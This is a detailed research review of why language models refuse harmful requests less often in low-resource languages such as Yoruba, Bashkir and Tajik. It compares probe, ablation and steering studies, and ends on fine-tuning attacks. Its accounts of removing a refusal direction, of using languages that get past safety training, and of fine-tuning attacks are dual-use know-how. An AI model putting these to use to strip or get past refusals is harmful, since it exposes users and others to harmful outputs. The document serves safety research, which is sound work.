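*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in encoded form, describes two opposite remedies. If the harm signal is intact, developers need to repair how the model uses it. If the signal has degraded, they need more or better safety data. The researchers tried to use a probe to determine which remedy suited their own results, but withdrew the attempt.

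An invented example shows how three different causes can produce the same refusal rate. Suppose that harmfulness scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 in every group, and that the model refuses any request scoring above 6. For harmless mean $\mu_N$ and harmful mean $\mu_H$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{1.5\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{harmful refusal rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - 6}{1.5}\right),$$

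where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The harmless refusal rate uses $\mu_N$ in place of $\mu_H$. In the action failure, a later step also turns only a quarter of the scores above 6 into refusals, so both refusal rates are a quarter of what the formula gives.

| Invented case | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | AUROC | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 99.6% | under 0.1% |
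| Recognition failure | 4 | 5 | 0.68 | 25% | 9% |
| Score shift | 0 | 5 | 0.99 | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Action failure | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 25% | under 0.1% |

The harmful refusal rate is 25% in all three failures. The harmless refusal rate is weak evidence of the recognition failure, but the score shift and the action failure cannot be told apart without examining the model's internals.

Now add 5 to every score, as if someone had added the harmfulness direction to every request.

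| Invented case, after adding 5 | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition failure | 99.6% | 98% |
| Score shift | 99.6% | 25% |
| Action failure | 25% | 6% |

Only the score shift improves in a useful way, and even there the model now refuses a quarter of harmless requests. A smaller push of 3.5 would work better, with the model refusing 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. In the recognition failure, the model now refuses nearly everything. In the action failure, higher scores don't help because the fault occurs after the score is computed.

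### Why researchers disagree about the score shift

In the invented score shift, the distance between the two means is half what it is in English, but the AUROC has fallen only from 1.00 to 0.99. A researcher could correctly say that the model recognises harm only half as strongly, based on the distance, or that it still recognises harm but its threshold is in the wrong place, based on the AUROC.

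The number of extra harmless requests refused after the repair helps to show how much of the problem is calibration. If both means had fallen by 5, to −5 and 5, adding 5 would restore the English scores exactly, with no extra refusals of harmless requests. In the example only the harmful mean fell, so the repair does cause extra refusals, because some of the separation between the means is gone.

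Papers therefore classify these failures differently. Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to insufficient separation between harmful and harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues find that harmful requests score lower but remain separable, and they count this as an action failure that recalibration can repair. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, reply that a new threshold can work even on a weak representation, so successful recalibration doesn't show that the representation is intact. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, call the case Aziz and colleagues describe "subthreshold activation" and mostly classify it as a mixed failure, in which both the harm signal and the refusal signal are weakened.

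Where the activations are read adds a further ambiguity. Aziz and colleagues read them at the final token, and Balani and Panda at the last token after the chat template. Balani and Panda say that their probe targets harmfulness, but Zhao and colleagues found that this position mainly encodes refusal. A low score there could mean either that the model represented little harm by the end of the request, or that it represented the harm in full but did not carry it over into the template tokens. The second case would be an action failure that looks like a score shift. Reading activations at both the end of the request and the end of the template, in the same language, would help to distinguish the two cases.

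### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Recognition failure | Score shift | Action failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for harm | Poor separation | Good separation, lower harmful scores than in English | Good separation, scores as high as in English |
| Adding the harmfulness direction | Refusal of harmful and harmless requests rises together | Refusal of harmful requests rises well before that of harmless ones | Little improvement |
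| Adjusting a probe's threshold | No threshold works well | The English threshold misses many harmful requests, and a lower one catches them | The English threshold already works |

These predictions mean little unless the probe is tested fairly. A probe may separate harmful prompts from plainly harmless ones by their vocabulary, which the hard negatives discussed earlier are meant to reveal. If a probe trained on English separates prompts poorly in another language, the model may only be encoding harm differently in that language. A probe trained on that language would then succeed, and the English probe's failure would not show that the model fails to recognise harm.

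Tests of addition also need harmless requests, because in the invented example only those requests show that adding 5 doesn't repair the recognition failure. In an action failure, adding the harmfulness direction supplies something the model already has, but adding a refusal direction after the faulty step could still produce refusals. A direction taken from the template tokens may add some of both harmfulness and refusal, which makes a success with it harder to interpret.

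Adjusting the threshold here means using the probe itself to decide which requests to refuse. In the example, the English threshold of 6 catches 99.6% of harmful requests in the action failure, because their scores are normal. In the score shift, it catches 25%, while a threshold of 2.5 catches 95% and flags 5% of harmless requests. In the recognition failure, the best compromise is a threshold of 4.5, which catches 63% of harmful requests and flags 37% of harmless ones.

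One kind of action failure would contradict the prediction about addition. Suppose that harmful Yoruba requests score 10 on average, as in English, but the model refuses only above 11 in Yoruba. It would again refuse 25% of them, and adding 5 to every score would raise this to 99.6%, while the model would refuse almost no harmless requests. Successful addition therefore can't rule out an action failure unless the researchers also compare the original scores with those in English.

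## Whether one refusal direction works in every language

Llama 3.1 answers most harmful requests in Yoruba but refuses some. Wang and colleagues asked whether refusals in other languages depend on the same direction in the activations as refusals in English. They found a refusal direction using English prompts, then removed it while models responded to harmful requests in other languages. Refusal rates fell sharply in nearly all of those languages. The experiment doesn't test whether the models recognise harm equally well in each language.

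### Removing the English direction

Wang and colleagues first measured how often three models complied with the 572 harmful test prompts in each of 14 languages. They translated the answers into English and used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to decide which were refusals.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
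| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

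Yoruba has by far the highest compliance rate in all three models. Among the other languages, compliance follows resource level only loosely. Japanese, a high-resource language, has a higher compliance rate than Thai in every model.

To choose the English direction, the researchers first discarded any candidate whose ablation changed the model's first-token probabilities by more than 0.2 in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This filter matters because a model too damaged to write a sentence would also stop refusing. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose ablation most reduced the refusal score.

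The chosen direction passes a reasonable check in English. Ablating it in Llama cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5% to 68.0%. Ablating two candidates that the procedure did not select left refusal at 100% and 55%, and did more harm to the model's general ability. So removing an arbitrary difference between the two sets of prompts isn't enough to eliminate refusal.

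Wang and colleagues then ablated the English refusal direction in every language, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Compliance rose sharply in all the safety-aligned languages. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from 57% to 87%, so the ablation removed about 70% of Gemma's refusals.

Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one. Ablating any of them brought compliance close to or above 90% in the safety-aligned languages, and took Gemma above 90% in Yoruba. The researchers count all three source languages as safety-aligned, which is questionable for Qwen because it complied with 21% of the harmful Thai prompts before any ablation. If anything, this strengthens their case, since it shows that a direction can transfer even from a language in which the model refuses somewhat unreliably. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language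 Models* (2025) reports similar transfer from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

Unlike directions from the other source languages, those computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to most other languages. They transferred somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

### Parallel directions and poor separation

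Wang and colleagues explain that refusal directions transfer between languages because they are roughly parallel, so removing one removes most of the others. They compared each language's refusal direction with the harmful-minus-harmless differences in the other languages and found high cosine similarities, peaking around layer 12 in Llama.

How parallel they need to be is easy to work out. Suppose that refusal in Yoruba depends on a direction $\hat r_{yo}$ and that an activation has strength $s$ along it. If the cosine similarity with the English direction $\hat r_{en}$ is $c$, then ablating the English direction leaves

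$$\hat r_{yo} \cdot \big(s\,\hat r_{yo} - s\,c\,\hat r_{en}\big) = s\,(1 - c^2).$$

Only 19% of the signal remains at $c = 0.9$, compared with 75% at $c = 0.5$. Merely similar directions wouldn't explain a near-total loss of refusal.

If the same direction controls refusal in every language, something else has to explain why models refuse less outside English. Wang and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal is weaker in other languages because models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly. In two-dimensional projections of the activations, the two groups form distinct clusters in English and overlap more in other languages, and the harmful prompts that models answered lie between the clusters. The researchers also measure the separation with silhouette scores, shown here next to the compliance rates.

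| Language | Llama: complied | Llama: silhouette | Qwen: complied | Qwen: silhouette | Gemma: complied | Gemma: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.4960 | 9.6% | 0.3887 | 0.4% | 0.3063 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.2182 | 13.5% | 0.2406 | 1.4% | 0.2878 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.2273 | 14.9% | 0.1958 | 3.1% | 0.2831 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.2406 | 21.0% | 0.2142 | 4.5% | 0.2762 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.3165 | 74.0% | 0.2882 | 56.6% | 0.2301 |

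Gemma fits the account well, since its silhouette scores fall steadily as compliance rises. One exception is Korean, which Wang and colleagues report in an appendix and which has both a higher score and a higher compliance rate than Thai. Llama doesn't fit, because its score is higher in Yoruba (0.3165) than in German (0.2182), yet it complies with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Its score also drops by more than half from English to German, but compliance barely changes. Qwen shows the same anomaly.

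Wang and colleagues noticed this and suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is poorly separated from the harmless ones, and that the compactness raises the score. That could well be right, since the silhouette score depends on both compactness and separation. But if compactness can push Yoruba above German, German's low score may reflect prompts that are widely spread yet still well separated along the refusal direction. The scores then can't establish poor separation in German, Chinese or Thai either. The account might still be true, but supporting it requires measuring separation along the refusal direction itself.

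Another experiment by Wang and colleagues bears on the claim that answered prompts lie in between. They computed a vector by subtracting the mean activation of refused harmful prompts from that of answered ones. Subtracting this vector from the activations of answered prompts reduced compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and language. Adding it to the activations of refused prompts made models comply with 20% to 100% of them. These results support the idea that a graded signal determines whether a model answers or refuses. They are weaker evidence about whether models recognize harm, because the researchers built the vector from the outcome they wanted to change, and the six languages they tested did not include Yoruba.

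### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so it was unclear whether it was typical of such languages. To find out, Ivanova repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Before any change to its activations, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

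High compliance before ablation makes the results hard to interpret. When Ivanova ablated the direction computed from Tajik prompts, compliance rose from 4.9% to 33.2% in English but stayed at 92.0% in Tajik. The final rates alone would wrongly suggest that the ablation worked in Tajik and largely failed in English.

Ivanova corrects for this with a normalised effect. Let $c_{\text{base}}$ be the compliance rate before ablation and $c_{\text{post}}$ the rate after it. Ablation can only create new compliance among the requests that the model had refused, a share of $1 - c_{\text{base}}$. If it turns a fraction $\Delta$ of these into compliance and leaves the rest alone, then

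$$c_{\text{post}} = c_{\text{base}} + \Delta\,(1 - c_{\text{base}}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}.$$

A $\Delta$ of 1 means that every refusal disappeared, and 0 means no net change. Ablating the Tajik direction gives a $\Delta$ of $(0.920 - 0.920)/0.080 = 0$ in Tajik and $(0.332 - 0.049)/0.951 = 0.30$ in English. The table shows compliance after each ablation, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

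| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.0) | 99.8% (1.0) | 97.7% (0.8) | 99.1% (0.9) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.9) | 95.5% (0.9) | 89.5% (0.1) | 96.5% (0.6) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.0) | 43.9% (0.3) | 72.2% (−1.3) | 84.6% (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.3) | 71.9% (0.6) | 88.6% (0.1) | 92.0% (0.0) |

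Ablating the English direction raised compliance by only seven points in Tajik, compared with 75 in Belarusian, because compliance in Tajik was already so high that it could rise by little more than seven. The correction also accounts for this, so the English direction no longer looks weak in Tajik.

The normalised effect is also unstable when compliance starts near the ceiling. Qwen refused only about 46 of the 572 Tajik prompts, so each prompt that switches between refusal and compliance moves $\Delta$ by 0.02, around ten times as much as in English. The effect of the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, 0.13 before rounding, could easily be zero, since the 95% confidence interval for compliance after ablation runs from 86.9% to 92.1% and includes the starting rate. Negative values can also become very large. The −1.3 for Bashkir represents a 16-point fall in compliance, which is more than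 noise but smaller than the normalised value suggests. Ivanova doesn't explain why removing a supposed refusal direction would make compliance fall. The ablation may have damaged the answers in a way that led WildGuard to classify them as refusals.

Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages fail to modulate refusal reliably on any target. This is about right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. By her own formula, the Tajik direction removed 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English, even though it had no measurable effect in Tajik. Since it worked in other languages, the difference between harmful and harmless Tajik prompts must contain part of the shared direction.

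The directions for different languages are less parallel than in the original study. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, only the Belarusian direction lines up well with it. The Bashkir direction is nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. By the calculation above, if refusals in Bashkir depended on the Bashkir direction, ablating the English one would not affect those refusals. But ablating the English direction removed 81% of them. Most likely, refusal in Bashkir depends on the English direction, and subtracting average activations in Bashkir fails to find it.

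The choice of layer may be one reason. Ivanova found that the Bashkir differences align best with the refusal signal at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik ones at around layers 20 to 25. She measured all her silhouette scores at layer 30, so the low scores may partly result from that choice. The scores were 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. They track compliance much more closely than Wang and colleagues' scores do for Llama and the smaller Qwen, with only Bashkir and Tajik swapped.

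Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, provide further evidence against parallel directions. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. At layer 16 of three models, they subtracted the mean activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones in each language and measured how much of the English difference the result contained:

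$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} = \cos(r_{en}, r_{\ell}) \times \frac{|r_{\ell}|}{|r_{en}|}$$

The share was below 10% in every case but one, and often slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, with a cosine similarity of 0.46. Harmful Swahili prompts therefore moved Llama's activations in a partly different direction from harmful English prompts, and only about 60% as far (0.27 / 0.46). In Mistral and Qwen, the cosine similarity for Swahili was slightly negative.

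### Adding the direction

Wang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding the English direction to see whether refusal returned. Compliance fell close to zero in most languages, but Gemma's compliance in Yoruba fell only from 58% to 28%. They comment that it is hard to induce refusal in a language where safety alignment does not exist. That seems a little strong, because Gemma refused over 40% of the Yoruba requests without the added direction.

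Ivanova's results are similar. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. In Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, a little over half of the requests the model had answered became refusals. The English direction can therefore cause refusals in Bashkir and Tajik when those languages' own directions can't. This again suggests that the final step towards refusal exists in these languages, but that the method fails to find it from their own prompts.

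Both papers report the effect of adding the refusal direction only for harmful requests, which is a serious gap. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested this in English on both harmful and harmless prompts, and found that refusals of both rose. If Qwen also came to refuse half of the harmless Tajik requests it had answered, the drop from 92% to 43% on harmful ones would not be evidence that it recognizes harm in Tajik.

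Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, measured refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts. The method finds activations whose projection onto the English refusal direction is below a set minimum and raises them to it. With the strongest intervention in Qwen2.5-7B, refusal of harmful prompts in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers, rose from 2% to 51%, while the model refused 6% of harmless ones. In Hausa, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 4% to 55%, but the model also refused 50% of harmless ones. By the tests in the previous section, Igala looks like a score shift and Hausa much more like a recognition failure, even though the model and the direction are the same. In Llama-3-8B, the intervention was useless in every language because the model then refused nearly all harmless prompts.

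These results need a lot of caution. Faruna used 50 harmless prompts per language, so 6% is three prompts. Many of the smaller models' apparent refusals were statements that the model was unsure of the language. The starting rates are also suspicious, because Faruna reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic prompts, while Wang and colleagues found that the same model refused about 84% of theirs. Different prompts could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, and Faruna's method of counting refusals may miss many in Arabic. Undercounting may also explain the finding that the push made Arabic refusals even rarer. The experiment is worth repeating with better measurement, because it is the one that could separate the explanations.

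### From shared refusal to shared recognition

Suppose that a model refuses whenever the projection $s = \hat r \cdot x$ exceeds 6, with the same $\hat r$ and threshold in every language. Harmful requests typically score 10 in English and 5 in Yoruba. Ablation sets $s$ to zero in both languages, so the model stops refusing in both. The result would be the same if harmful Yoruba requests usually scored 1 and only a few passed the threshold, because the score after ablation doesn't depend on the score before it. Ablation can therefore remove refusal in every language even if harmful requests in some languages rarely trigger it.

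When researchers add the refusal direction, the original score affects only how much they need to add. If the model refuses above a score of 6, a language in which harmful requests score 5 needs an addition of just over 1, and a language in which they score 1 needs just over 5. A single large addition would produce refusal in both. The two languages could therefore share the final step that turns a score into a refusal, even though harmful requests score very differently in each.

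Wang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They argue that separation is worse outside English, and they describe their work as analyzing what happens after a model identifies harm. They took their directions from the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal. But their title uses the word "universal", which a reader could easily take to cover harm as well.

They also dropped harmful prompts with negative refusal scores, so each direction describes only prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse. Llama refuses about 17% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and the other 83% matter most for explaining the failure. The parallel directions therefore support only the narrower claim that when a model does refuse in Yoruba, it refuses in much the same way as in English. Oppong and colleagues averaged over harmful prompts whether or not the model would refuse them, which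 may be one reason they found so little alignment.

The filter could also explain why directions from Bashkir and Tajik are so poor. The method calls for 160 harmful prompts per language to compute and choose the direction. If refusal scores roughly track actual refusals and a model refuses 8% of harmful requests in Tajik, it would take about 2,000 prompts to get 160 that pass the filter. The score may also miss some refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B in Yoruba, the only token that counts as opening a refusal is "Mo", a Yoruba word for "I", so a refusal written in English would count as compliance.

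The transfer rules out the possibility that refusal in these languages uses a separate mechanism that safety training never reached. Ablating the English direction removes most of the refusals that remain, even in Bashkir and Tajik, and adding it restores many that are missing. The failure must therefore lie mostly before this final step, either because the model detects less harm in the first place or because it detects the harm but does not pass that information on. A single model could be much better at one of these than the other. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, and found a harm direction that English and five Indian languages largely share but that lies almost at right angles to the change in activations that produces a refusal.

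## Whether harm is encoded alike in different languages

A model could use the same final step towards refusal in every language and still represent harm differently in each. Whether it does depends partly on what "the same representation" means. Researchers have made at least four different claims of this kind, and some of their disagreements come from testing different ones.

### Four claims about shared harm

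| Claim | Test, with Yoruba as the example |
|---|---|
| Harm is readable in each language | Train a probe on Yoruba prompts and test it on other Yoruba prompts |
| One probe reads harm in both languages | Train a probe on English prompts and test it on Yoruba prompts |
| The directions are parallel | Subtract harmless from harmful activations in each language and compare the results |
| The directions are interchangeable | Add or remove the English direction on Yoruba prompts and see whether the model treats them as more or less harmful |

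A probe trained on Yoruba can use any difference between harmful and harmless prompts, including one that exists only in Yoruba, so its success doesn't show that English encodes harm the same way. A probe trained on English that also works in Yoruba is stronger evidence, because the two languages must then share part of the difference.

That part can be quite small. Take the invented model from earlier, in which harmful and harmless English requests lie 10 apart on average along the harmfulness direction, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose that the two groups lie just as far apart in Yoruba, but along a direction whose cosine similarity with the English one is $c$. Along the English direction the gap is then $10c$, and with the same spread as before, the English probe's score in Yoruba is

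$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{10c}{1.5\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

At $c = 0.3$ this gives 0.92, which most researchers would call good transfer. Yet the two directions are 73 degrees apart, and by the ablation formula in the previous section, removing the English direction would leave $1 - 0.3^2$, or 91%, of the Yoruba signal. A probe can therefore transfer well between directions that are far from parallel and can't replace each other.

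One of the third and fourth claims can also be true without the other, as was the case for refusal in Ivanova's Bashkir results. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a different direction.

For harm, as opposed to refusal, the fourth claim seems the least tested. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova took their directions from template tokens and counted refusals. A more direct test would adapt the question task that Zhao and colleagues used in English. A researcher would ask the model in Yoruba whether a harmless request could cause harm, add the English harmfulness direction to the request's tokens, and see whether the answer changes to yes.

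### Meaning in the middle layers

Several experiments suggest that a model's middle layers represent a text's meaning in a form that depends only weakly on its language. This general finding is a reason to expect that harm, too, is encoded at least partly alike in different languages.

One method is the logit lens. A model chooses its next token by comparing the final layer's activation with a stored vector for each token. Researchers can make the same comparison at an earlier layer to see which token its activation is closest to. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues did this while Llama 2 models translated single words, for example from French to Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word for the concept scored above the Chinese one, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts, and that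 its space of concepts lies closer to English than to other languages. They don't conclude that it literally translates through English.

Wu and colleagues generalised this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2025). They found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar activations in the middle layers, and the same holds to some extent for code and images. Shifting these activations in a direction computed from English text also changed the model's output in other languages.

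In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas and colleagues (2025) causally tested whether a model encodes concepts alike in different languages. They copied activations from one word-translation prompt into another with a different word and target language. At suitable layers, this changed the concept the model wrote but not the language. When they instead inserted a concept's activations averaged over several languages, the model translated the concept at least as well as before. If the model encoded the concept differently in each language, the average should have been useless.

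There is good evidence for even the strongest of the four claims when it is applied to single words. Harm is a harder case because it usually depends on the whole request, not on any one word. Common words in well-covered languages are also the easiest test. A model can place a Yoruba request in the shared space only if it understands enough Yoruba. The small models that Nawal and colleagues tested understood so few of the Igbo requests that a shared space for meaning would have helped them little.

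### Harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong and colleagues tested the third claim in four African languages and concluded that English safety geometry mostly doesn't carry over. Their harmful prompts come from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. Each question has a corrected literal translation and a version that native speakers wrote to sound natural in their culture. Some of these versions differ only slightly from the translation, and in one Swahili pair only the word for "fake" changes.

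The table gives the retained share of the English difference at layer 16 for both versions.

| Language | Mistral: literal | Mistral: adapted | Llama: literal | Llama: adapted | Qwen: literal | Qwen: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −2.9% | −1.6% | −3.7% | 1.0% | −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | 1.9% | −7.4% | −7.6% | −1.2% | 0.5% |
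| Swahili | −7.4% | −7.7% | 27.3% | 27.7% | −1.1% | −2.3% |

Cultural adaptation lowered the share in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about three points, so the language matters far more here than the wording. The cosine similarity between the literal and adapted differences was 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this to suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts in these languages but don't route them to the safety mechanism, which would be an action failure.

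The high similarity is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both differences subtract the same harmless mean. Suppose that literal and adapted prompts both differ from the harmless ones by a common vector $g$, which could reflect their topic, their source or the fact that they are questions. Each version also has a part of its own, $a$ or $b$:

$$r_{\text{lit}} = g + a, \qquad r_{\text{adapt}} = g + b.$$

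If all three parts are at right angles and $a$ and $b$ are equally long, then

$$\cos(r_{\text{lit}}, r_{\text{adapt}}) = \frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2 + |a|^2}.$$

With $g$ five times as long as $a$, the cosine similarity is 25/26, or about 0.96, even though $a$ and $b$ have nothing in common. A model that had learned no Amharic could easily produce a similarity this high just by giving two similar-looking Amharic questions similar activations.

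The source of the harmless prompts matters for the low shares too. For English, Oppong and colleagues took them from a prompt-safety dataset. For Twi they used a corpus of parallel English and Twi text, and for the other three languages they used collections of instructions from the Aya project, a multilingual data effort. So the harmful prompts are translations of one another across languages, but the harmless ones aren't. Each difference then contains harm, $h$, plus whatever separates Do-Not-Answer from that language's harmless set:

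$$r_{en} = h + g_{en}, \qquad r_{\ell} = h + g_{\ell}.$$

Suppose that harm has exactly the same direction and length in both languages, and that the other parts are at right angles to it and to each other. The retained share is then

$$\frac{r_{en} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} = \frac{|h|^2}{|h|^2 + |g_{en}|^2}.$$

If the English datasets differ three times as much in other respects as they do in harm, the share is 10%. A retained share under 10% is therefore compatible with a model that represents harm identically in both languages. This is only a possibility, because nobody has measured the length of $g_{en}$ here. But the choice of prompts clearly affects the English difference. In Qwen, its squared length is 234 in the comparison with Twi and 325 in the comparison with Swahili, although both values come from English prompts in the same model.

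Oppong and colleagues took their readings at the last token of the input, which may add to the problem. If no template followed the prompt, that token would often be a question mark for the harmful prompts and a full stop for many sentences from a parallel corpus. The difference between the averages would then come partly from punctuation.

Mismatched datasets can't fully explain these results. The Hausa and Swahili prompts came from the same Aya collection, yet Llama retained 27% in Swahili and nothing in Hausa. Mistral and Qwen also retained nothing on the same Swahili prompts. Native speakers who reviewed the answers found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages. The measure therefore probably reflects something real about how Llama handles Swahili, even if the low numbers elsewhere are hard to interpret.

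A moderately resourced language with reliable refusals would have been a useful control. The paper argues that none exists for open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the study, refused about nine in ten of Wang and colleagues' harmful requests in Thai and Polish. If the retained share were also below 10% in Thai, the low share would have little to do with refusal. An even simpler control would be to compute the English difference twice, with harmless prompts from two different datasets, and measure how much of the first difference the second retains.

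The claim that the models understood the prompts also needs better support. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as a case where the model clearly understood the language and the intent but complied anyway. However, the appendix note beside that example records a failure to understand the literal prompt and limited understanding of the adapted one. Their reviewers found that Mistral understood all four languages poorly, and Qwen sometimes answered Twi prompts in French or Amharic prompts in Chinese. At least some of these cases look like failures of understanding, and the natural explanation for those would be that the model did not recognize the harm.

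Oppong and colleagues also trained a probe on English prompts and applied it to the other languages. In Mistral, the probe classified harmful Swahili prompts as unsafe with fairly high confidence, although the Swahili difference pointed slightly away from the English one. This could be a real case of the second claim holding without the third. However, the researchers report the probe's confidence only for harmful prompts, and a probe that classified all Swahili text as unsafe would give the same result.

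### Why the measured angles differ so much

Other studies have found widely different angles between the harm directions of different languages. Kompella and Mahajan report a cosine similarity near 0.9 in Sarvam-30B, an angle of about 26 degrees. Ifebi and colleagues report angles of 85 to 90 degrees between English and their lowest-resource languages, about what two unrelated directions would give. These results needn't contradict each other, because at least four choices could change the angle substantially.

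The most obvious factor is the model's language coverage. A language with little text on the web can still have plenty in the training data of a model built for it, as Sarvam-30B was for Indian languages. The same language could therefore be low-resource for Llama but not for Sarvam.

The choice of harmless prompts affects how parallel the harm directions look across languages. PolyRefuse uses translations of the same two English sets of harmful and harmless prompts, so any difference in topic or style between the sets appears in every language. This difference adds a common part to every direction and makes the directions look more parallel than harm alone would. When the harmless prompts come from a different source in each language, differences in topic or style make the directions look less parallel.

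Languages may reach the shared representation at different layers, as Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik suggest. Oppong and colleagues report their main results at layer 16 for every model, which is halfway through Llama and Mistral but 57% of the way through Qwen. Comparing languages at a single layer could miss a match between an earlier layer in English and a later one in Hausa.

Token position affects both what an activation represents and how much it depends on the language of the request. Directions from the template tokens will tend to be more similar across languages than directions from the last word of the request, because the template tokens are the same in every language. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the template-token directions are also more likely to reflect refusal than harm.

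Sampling error also pulls measured angles towards 90 degrees, and it does so more in languages where the harm signal is weak. Let $s$ be the typical distance of an activation from its group's mean. With $n$ prompts in each group, the difference between two group means has an error of typical length $s\sqrt{2/n}$. If that error spreads over thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. It makes the estimated difference longer without making it more similar to the English one, so

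$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \frac{|r|}{\sqrt{|r|^2 + 2s^2/n}},$$

where the English direction is taken to be exact. Suppose that $n$ is 128 and that $s$ is 8 times the length of $r$. A true cosine similarity of 0.9 would then come out at 0.64. If $r$ were half as long, because the model registers harm half as strongly, it would come out at 0.40. Error alone wouldn't produce a right angle from these numbers, but it could make a weaker signal look like a different one. To check, researchers can split the prompts of one language in half, compute the direction from each half, and compare the two. The agreement between halves shows roughly how much agreement with English the data could reveal.

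Plots of activations can mislead in a similar way, because a model's activations must encode the prompt's language and so will differ between languages whatever the topic. Oppong and colleagues found that prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic form compact clusters apart from the English ones, and they take this as evidence against a universal representation of harm. But the clusters would also be far apart if every Hausa activation were the activation for the same prompt in English plus a large fixed offset, and in that case the harm directions in the two languages would be exactly parallel.

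### Evidence from the weights

Another approach looks for what languages share in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, instead of in its activations. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models on 100 harmful request-and-answer pairs in a single language. They then measured the percentage of answers in several languages that two automatic judges both called harmful. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B in English alone raised this percentage from 0% to 51% in English, from 3% to 43% in Arabic and from 9% to 40% in Bengali.

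To find out why, they scored each weight by how much its change during fine-tuning affected the model's loss on harmful answers in a given language:

$$\text{importance} = \left|\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(x)\,\right|$$

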